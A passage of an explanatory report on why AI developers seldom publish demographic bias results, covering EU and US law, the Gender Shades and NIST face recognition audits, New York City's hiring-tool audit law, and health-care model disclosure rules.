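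Van Bekkum illustrates the difficulty with an example based on an audit of the Dutch agency that pays student grants. Students who live with their parents get less money, and an AI system looks for those who falsely claim to have moved out. It uses their age, their type of education and the distance to their parents' home. These don't include ethnicity, but together they might predict it. To check whether the system singles out an ethnic group, the agency needs to know students' ethnicity. The real auditors lacked that data and tested for bias against groups that discrimination law doesn't specifically protect.

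A company can use sensitive data if people give explicit consent. This works for a developer who pays volunteers to test a speech recogniser, but much less well for a company checking past decisions about thousands of applicants. Van Bekkum notes that organisations often can't obtain valid consent.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, included an exception in Article 10(5) that let only providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, use sensitive data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. In July 2026, before the high-risk rules had started to apply, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a, which took effect this summer.

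Article 4a also covers companies that deploy high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can now rely on it. For these additional companies, the suspected bias must be likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Everyone who uses the exception has to meet several conditions:

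- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- The company limits reuse of the data, secures it and controls who can see it.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The company deletes it once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- The company records why it needed the data.

Under these conditions, an outside auditor may not be able to see the data, and a developer that has deleted it can't use it to test the next version. But the conditions concern personal records, and a table of error rates for large groups usually identifies nobody, so a developer can publish it. The developer would have to be more careful with results for a group of six people.

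Article 4a permits these tests but doesn't require them, though the AI Act's separate high-risk rules sometimes do. Those rules include a duty to examine datasets for bias, which EU lawmakers have postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that are already regulated (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). As of December 2026, European developers have wider permission to measure bias, but that duty doesn't yet apply. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR itself was still in the legislative process in July (DLA Piper, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

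### American rules on asking borrowers

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from asking applicants about their race, color, religion, national origin or sex. The exceptions are in the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*. Mortgage lenders, however, have to collect race, ethnicity and sex for most home loans so that regulators can look for discrimination. Researchers can therefore study gaps in mortgage lending much more easily than gaps in credit cards or car loans.

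Any lender may also ask for the information to run a "self-test" of its compliance with the law. The Federal Reserve, which then wrote the regulation, added this exception in *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2003) while keeping the general ban for non-mortgage credit. The lender has to tell applicants why it is asking, that they don't need to answer, and that it can't legally hold their answers or their refusal against them. It also has to tell them if it plans to guess from their appearance or surname when they don't answer.

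Regulation B's ban is stricter than Article 9 of the GDPR in one respect, since it covers sex, but it applies only to credit. A company that develops a chatbot or a speech recogniser isn't handling loan applications, so Regulation B doesn't prevent it from recruiting volunteers and recording their race. Even lenders can estimate race from names and addresses, and many do.

### How a published gap could be used in court

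American discrimination law recognises two main kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* traces disparate impact to the 1971 Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991.

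In an employment case, the plaintiff must first show that a particular practice caused a significant disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. A published fairness gap could help the plaintiff with the first step, and published results for two versions of a model could help with the last.

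An error rate on a model card is usually weaker evidence of discrimination than it sounds, because plaintiffs typically compare how often an employer selected people from each group, while fairness researchers often compare error rates. Suppose a hiring model has false positive and false negative rates of 20% for both groups, and that 50% of group A and 20% of group B are qualified. The model selects 50% of A and only 32% of B. A card that reported only error rates would show no gap, although the difference in selection could support a claim. A card can also show a gap in error rates when the model selects both groups equally often.

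The people in the developer's test may also differ from those who applied to the employer, and the employer may have changed the model or let managers override its output. A plaintiff's lawyer could still use the gap to decide what to investigate, and the company would find it harder to deny that it knew of a problem.

Withholding a result gives a company limited protection, because a court can order the company to hand over internal documents. A cautious lawyer therefore has a reason to advise the company not to run the test, or to run it under legal privilege, which lets a company keep certain documents from its opponents.

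Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the results of a lender's qualifying self-test are privileged if the lender acts to correct any likely violation. The lender loses the privilege if it uses the results to defend itself or voluntarily publishes any part of them, which gives it a strong reason to keep them off a model card.

Documented testing can also help a defendant. A company that has compared several versions of a model can show that it looked for a less discriminatory one. California's employment regulations on automated decision systems, which took effect in October 2025, make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant in a discrimination case. A court can consider how good and how recent the tests were, what they found and how the employer responded.

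The defence works best for a company that acted on what it found. It also depends on having records, which the company can keep private until it needs them. Legal risk therefore better explains why a company would not publish results than why it would not test at all.

Legal risk is also a more plausible explanation for some products than for others. A company that sells a hiring model has customers who make exactly the decisions that employment law covers. A BBQ score, which pools questions about book clubs and school conferences, is far removed from any particular decision. The overall pattern of reporting also doesn't match exposure to American law. In Reuel and colleagues' count, American developers reported considerably more on bias than Chinese developers did. The two countries differ in many other ways, but fear of American lawsuits is unlikely to be the main reason developers worldwide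 don't report bias results.

### The retreat from disparate impact

President Trump has tried to reduce the role of disparate impact in federal law. His Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Trump argued that such liability all but forces businesses to balance outcomes by race. He told agencies to give enforcement low priority, review pending cases and reconsider existing court settlements. He also told the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact rules.

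An executive order can't repeal an act of Congress, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII. State laws also remain in force unless a court or Congress overrides them.

The CFPB went further for lending by removing the disparate-impact provisions from Regulation B, in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), the agency received about 64,500 comments, and most commenters opposed the rule. The agency holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims, but courts may disagree.

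The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued on 29 October over the CFPB's rule rolling back fair lending protections. The National Consumer Law Center, which helps represent them, described the suit in a press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that it was the second suit against the rule.

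Some states are moving the other way. New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in September 2026. The lenders argue that the rule pushes them towards decisions based on race, which federal law prohibits (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). If they are right, a lender that publishes a racial gap could face a state claim for leaving it alone and a federal claim for correcting it in the wrong way. Replacing an inaccurate variable for everyone is legally much safer than setting a different cut-off for each race.

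The federal changes give a company less reason to fear that a federal agency will use its numbers against it, but also less reason to produce them. The second effect may matter more for lenders, since those Black and colleagues interviewed said they tested because regulators checked.

### The "woke AI" order and companies' reactions

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), under which federal agencies should buy only large language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. According to AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, and the order makes exceptions for national security systems.

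The order doesn't regulate what companies sell to buyers outside the federal government. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump as writing that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

In December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued guidance that requires federal agencies to ask vendors for basic documents, including an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card. This gives companies that want federal contracts a reason to write a card. But a vendor can address the guidance's principles of truth-seeking and neutrality without reporting error rates by race, sex or age.

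The two principles don't prevent a company from publishing those error rates either, since a speech recogniser's higher error rate with one dialect is a fact about its accuracy. Companies are more likely to be deterred by how they expect officials to react. Trump presented diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI in the order, and a company might worry that a long section on demographic bias would attract criticism. One person whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed described downplaying bias in the current political climate.

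Companies have been more open about political bias. In November 2025 Anthropic published its test of political even-handedness, along with results for its own model and its competitors'. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, lists them:

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
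| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic released these results while David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was accusing it of promoting liberal ideology. The timing suggests that political pressure gave it a reason to publish, but the pressure may not have prompted the work itself. Anthropic had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, and Fortune corrected Roytburg's article on this point. The episode shows that a developer can compare its models with other companies' models when an important customer cares about the subject. Federal agencies have made no similar request for error rates by demographic group.

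Federal policy can't explain why reporting on demographic bias began to decline. Reuel and colleagues found that it had already fallen by the end of 2024, before Trump signed either order. Their 2025 figures stop in September, too early to show the orders' full effect and before the guidance on buying AI models and the changes to lending rules.

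## Where fairness numbers were required or measured by outsiders

Outside testers with labeled data have published error rates by sex, age, skin type or region of birth for hundreds of face analysis systems, usually without a law requiring it. New York City requires employers to publish fairness figures for hiring tools, but researchers who checked 391 employers found figures from only 18. Such a requirement may produce few figures if each company decides whether it applies. No law in the EU, California or New York State requires the developer of a general-purpose model to publish a fairness score.

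### Gender Shades

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, offered software that labels a face as male or female. None of the three documented how accurate its software was on existing test sets. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) measured the accuracy themselves in *Gender Shades* and broke the results down by skin type and gender.

In two existing collections of faces, 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so the researchers built their own from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers split the scale into lighter and darker halves. They judged gender from names, titles and photographs, so the gender labels reflect how the politicians appear to others.

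These are the shares of each group that the software misclassified:

| | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

(Buolamwini and Gebru call this rate one minus the positive predictive value, but their totals show that it is the share of each group's faces that the software got wrong.)

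The three products were 88% to 94% accurate overall, but two of them misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women, which a buyer could not have guessed from the overall figures. The test set was large enough to establish a difference between groups. It included about 270 darker-skinned women, so the 95% interval for Microsoft's 20.8% error rate on that group runs from about 16% to 26%, while Microsoft's product made no mistakes on about 385 lighter-skinned men.

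The researchers also looked at South Africa alone to check whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained the gap. South Africa's photographs were sharp and consistent, and its parliament has both lighter-skinned and darker-skinned members. Among the 437 South African members pictured, Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else.

A few people labeled the whole test set, and companies of this size could easily have paid for the same work. A lack of labeled data is therefore a poor explanation for the missing figures in this case.

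### Companies that were named and companies that were not

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them in February 2018. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. By then all three original companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the others after about six months.

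The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates:

| | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |

Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate with every product. The overall error rates of the three original companies' software fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points as the gaps narrowed.

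The comparison suggests that publicity made the named companies act, but it isn't a controlled experiment. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved as well. Raji and Buolamwini had only these two companies to compare with the original three, and one of them, Kairos, had already responded publicly to the first study. The named companies knew how the test set was built and could have collected similar photographs, so their scores might overstate the improvement on other faces. Even so, Microsoft and Megvii nearly closed a large gap on this test within months, so the gap can't have been very hard to fix.

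IBM also reported its own error rate for darker-skinned women, 3.46% on a replica of the test, while the outside researchers measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the predictions in which its software was more than 99% confident, whereas the researchers had counted every prediction. Both figures may be correct, but IBM's would mislead a customer who needs an answer for every face.

Collecting more varied data and better labels can compromise people's privacy. In an attempt to get more varied data, IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces from photographs uploaded to Flickr by people who had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

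### The US government's face recognition tests

Software that labels gender works differently from software that recognises a particular person, so the Gender Shades results don't show how well face recognition works for each group. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, measured that directly. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports NIST's tests of 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people.

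The photographs came from applications for visas and immigration benefits, border crossings and police mugshots. Government records already gave each person's sex and age. Only the mugshots had race labels, so for the other photographs the researchers used country of birth instead and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

Face recognition can match photographs of two different people (a false positive) or fail to match two of the same person (a false negative). False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On the better-quality photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. But several algorithms developed in China had low false positive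 rates for East Asian faces, and some of the most accurate algorithms for searching a database had no detectable gap in false positives.

Grother and colleagues criticised other researchers for publishing only false negative rates. They recommended reporting both false positive and false negative rates for each group at a single threshold, because most systems apply one threshold to everyone. Adjusting the threshold until every group has the same false positive rate hides the gap in false positives, which is larger than the gap in false negatives.

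NIST still runs these tests. In 2023 it split the programme into one part for recognising people and another for tasks such as estimating age, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page lists every algorithm submitted for one-to-one matching, with its best and worst false positive rates across 50 groups (five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes). These tables were last updated on 5 March 2025, according to the page. In May 2026 NIST published age estimation results that showed demographic gaps shrinking among the newest algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

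Face recognition error rates still differ widely between demographic groups. In March 2025 the top-performing algorithm had a false positive rate of about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. NIST put the ratio at 358. The ratios were smaller for broader groups. Among the top ten algorithms, the rate for all West Africans was on average about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans, and the rate for women was 4.6 times the rate for men.

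Several things could distort these ratios. Even though NIST compares over a billion pairs of photographs, the estimates for narrow groups are noisy, and dividing one by another adds to the noise. Cameras and lighting differ between countries. Some countries may also have more photographs filed under the wrong name, which would make correct matches look like mistakes. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation of American Scientists that the difference between racial groups is closer to a factor of 1.5 in practice. The scientist has a commercial interest in a low figure but also sees how customers use the product.

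NIST's figures also come from a demanding comparison, since it pairs each person with strangers of the same sex, age group and region. In *Face Recognition*, a set of slides from June, Grother (2026) reports that one algorithm wrongly matched about one in 24,000 pairs of men aged 20 to 35 when both were from Eastern Europe, and one in 1,550 when both were from West Africa. Mistaken matches between men from different regions were usually much rarer.

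Repeated testing hasn't consistently narrowed the gaps between groups. The Federation of American Scientists compared successive versions of some leading algorithms from 2018 to 2026. Some developers had greatly reduced the gaps, while others had made no progress or got worse.

Developers choose whether to take part in NIST's test, and some don't. Those that do know that NIST will publish their gaps between groups next to their competitors'. They presumably accept this because a good ranking helps them sell. The test is free, protects their intellectual property, and uses photographs they have never seen, so they can't tune their software to those photographs as they could to a public test such as BBQ.

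### New York City's law on hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to commission an independent audit every year and publish the results. Employers must also tell applicants that they use such a tool.

The required measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group selected most often. Auditors calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

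Suppose a tool screens 900 applicants and passes some of them on to an interview:

| Group | Applicants | Passed on | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 84 | 28% | 0.93 |
| Black men | 100 | 29 | 29% | 0.97 |
| Black women | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.67 |

The tool selects 26% of women and 29.8% of men, a ratio of 0.87. It selects 24.5% of Black applicants and 29.1% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.84. Both ratios are above 0.8, the level below which American regulators have traditionally suspected discrimination. Only the table that combines sex and race shows that Black women are far less likely to get an interview. Mitchell and colleagues asked for results by intersectional group for this reason.

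The impact ratio is easy to require because an auditor can calculate it from who applied and whom the tool selected, without knowing who would have done the job well. For the same reason, it can't show whether the tool makes more mistakes about one group. A tool with equal error rates can still have a low impact ratio if a smaller share of one group is qualified.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested how well the law was working about five months after it took effect. They had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

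These figures don't show that the other 373 employers broke the law. It covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, which the city defines as meeting one of three conditions:

- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other factor.
- The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

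Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An employer that considers its tool outside the law doesn't have to tell anyone. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. The employer may have no such tool, may have decided the law doesn't apply, or may have an audit it chose not to publish.

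Dye's theory of disclosure predicts that companies can safely hide bad results when buyers can't tell which companies have results. Local Law 144 was supposed to remove that uncertainty, but the employers' discretion brought it back. Nearly all published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The audits can't show whether this is because most hiring tools meet that level or because employers with lower ratios didn't publish.

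Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their results. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more. An employer can comply by publishing a poor result, because the law sets no minimum impact ratio, but the law does not protect the employer from being sued over it.

A later search did not find many more audits. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every published report they could find by early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits.

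The New York State Comptroller's office examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits. In its December 2025 report, the office called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and its inaccurate reviews of employers, as DLA Piper describes in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA, a website about the law. The city has promised to enforce the law more actively.

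The law also places the duty on employers, most of which lease their tools from other companies. Employers and their auditors usually can't inspect the vendor's software or training data, so they can measure whom a tool selected but may not be able to find out why. The vendor could fix the tool but has no duty to publish anything.

### Health care

Hospitals and software companies describe clinical AI with a document like a model card, often called a model facts label. These labels usually report average performance across all patients, according to *Benchmarking bias* (Heming, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023), even though researchers have repeatedly measured differences by race, sex, age and type of insurance.

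Reports on approved medical devices have the same gap. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) found that only 3.6% of the approval documents for 692 devices reported the race or ethnicity of the people studied, so at most 3.6% could have included results by race. Reporting by sex is more common. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) found sex-specific data in 145 of 505 clinical evaluations, or 29%. Medical studies routinely record sex, so missing labels can't account for most of the other 71%.

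In January 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services published its HTI-1 rule, which was meant to improve the information that hospitals receive. The rule applies to companies that make certified health-record software. From the start of 2025, a company that supplied a predictive tool with this software, such as one that warns of sepsis, had to tell users, among other facts, how the developer had tried to make the tool fair and how fair its predictions were on test data. The company also had to share any available results from other hospitals' data.

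HTI-1 came closer than Local Law 144 to what Mitchell and colleagues wanted, since it put the duty on the company that supplied the tool. But it let the developer choose the fairness metric, so a hospital comparing two tools could receive figures based on different metrics. The information went to the software's users, and companies didn't have to publish it.

In December 2025, less than a year after these duties began, the department proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove them. The department called them "model card" requirements and said removing them would reduce the burden on software companies. A company that expects such a duty to end soon has less reason to invest in the test data needed to meet it.

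Even with a complete table of a model's performance by race and sex, a hospital might not know what to fix. Heming and colleagues found that a model for reading mammograms did worse on dense breast tissue, which is more common in Asian and Black women. Adjusting the model by race would raise the risk of false alarms for Black women with low breast density and leave white women with dense breasts underdiagnosed. In another test, a chest X-ray model's sensitivity and specificity differed by 23% between two types of X-ray machine. Heming and colleagues recommend that labels report factors such as breast density and machine type as well as demographic groups.

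### What laws ask of general-purpose developers

The newer laws on powerful AI models ask for very little about fairness:

| Law | What a developer must report about bias | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Methods for detecting identifiable biases in the data, where applicable | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Accuracy for specific groups the system will be used on | Authorities, and customers where appropriate |
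| California SB 53 | Nothing specific | – |
| New York RAISE Act | Nothing specific | – |

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models includes a Model Documentation Form. Developers can answer the form's question about bias by describing how they checked their training data, without measuring bias in the finished model.

The EU's rules for high-risk systems are much closer to the original model card. A company that sells hiring software will have to document how accurate it is for particular groups. These rules don't apply yet, so nobody can tell how well they work. They could indirectly affect the developer of a general-purpose model, when a company builds a high-risk product on the model and asks the developer for test results.

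The California and New York laws are mainly about catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps someone build a biological weapon. California also requires a short public report with each new frontier model, on matters such as its intended uses and the languages it supports. A developer could meet these duties with a system card that never mentions bias. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

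None of these laws requires a fairness score for a general-purpose model, so a system card without one isn't evidence that the company has broken them.

### What outsiders can and can't measure

When developers don't publish fairness numbers, third parties can sometimes produce them, and they already report on bias in more detail than developers do. Anyone with paid access to a model can send it the same request with different names, play it recordings of different accents, or run a public test such as BBQ. Researchers can also compare competing products on the same questions, which a company's own report rarely allows.

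Outside testers have more trouble with anything that depends on a company's private information:

| Question | Can an outsider answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does the model answer differently when only a name changes? | Yes |
| Does it make more mistakes with some dialects? | Yes, with labeled recordings |
| Which requests do its users make most often? | Only from partial data |
| Do women get worse answers than men in real conversations? | No, without users' chats and their gender |
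| Did a system prompt or safety filter cause a gap? | Rarely |
| Did the developer find the gap before release? | No |

Without private chats like those in OpenAI's study of users' names, outsiders can't estimate how often users experience a problem. They could invent similar requests, but they wouldn't know how common each kind is.

Companies can also dispute an outsider's settings. The American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots of other people. A disproportionate number of the 28 were people of color. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Amazon objected that the testers had used the default confidence threshold of 80% instead of the 99% its documentation recommended for police work, and that the mix of people in the mugshots could have skewed the result. The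 testers replied that a default setting this inaccurate was itself dangerous. If developers published error rates at several thresholds, customers could find the figure for the setting they use.

Outsiders usually start testing a model after its release, and their results can go out of date when the developer changes it. Their testing may also break the company's terms of service.

NIST avoids some of these problems because developers send it their software. It can test every product on the same photographs, at a threshold it chooses, and link each result to a specific version. But these versions may be prototypes, and NIST doesn't test how police forces or shops use them. Grother and colleagues advise system owners to also measure accuracy on their own photographs.

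A similar arrangement for chatbots could cover speech recognition or answers to medical questions, where a tester can prepare the correct answers in advance. It would need a trusted body with private test data and enough developers willing to take part. It still couldn't replace developers' own measurements, because only they can see their users' conversations.

### What the cases have in common

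The cases differ in four conditions that could affect whether anyone produces a fairness number:

| Case | Fixed task | Labeled data | Agreed metric | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades | Yes | Built by the researchers | Yes | None, only publicity |
| NIST tests | Yes | Government records | Yes | None, voluntary |
| Local Law 144 | Yes | Applicants' records, often incomplete | Set by the city | Weak |
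| HTI-1 | Yes, one for each tool | Patients' records | Left to developers | Certification of the software |
| General-purpose models | No | For a few tasks | No | None |

Gender Shades and the NIST tests met the first three conditions and produced detailed results without enforcement. Local Law 144 set a fixed task and metric, yet few employers published results. The main difference is who ran the test and controlled the results. In face analysis, outsiders had the labeled photographs and published what they found. Under Local Law 144, the employer holds the data, pays the auditor and decides whether the law applies. Enforcement probably matters most when the organization being tested has this much control. American lenders also control their own data, and they test for discrimination because regulators examine them.

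These cases also suggest that missing labels and disagreement over metrics are easier to overcome than companies' reluctance to publish. Researchers can create labels for a narrow task at modest cost, and a regulator can end an argument over metrics by choosing one, though the choice will leave out some kinds of unfairness. Publicity led three companies to improve their software, but IBM's own figure was still far more favorable to its product than the outside test's result.

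These conclusions are tentative because the cases are few and weren't chosen at random. Face analysis attracted testers partly because its errors were large and easy to demonstrate, and police use of it made the results newsworthy. A less prominent product with the same gap might have drawn no attention, and its maker might have ignored a critical study. Hiring tools and face recognition also differ in many ways besides enforcement, including their customers, their legal risks and the age of the industry.

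The evidence is even weaker for general-purpose models, because every case here involved a product with a specific task. A law could require error rates by group for particular uses of a chatbot, such as transcribing speech, and the face recognition tests suggest that developers could comply. Nobody has yet tested whether they would do so honestly, or whether readers could infer much from the results about the chatbot's other uses.
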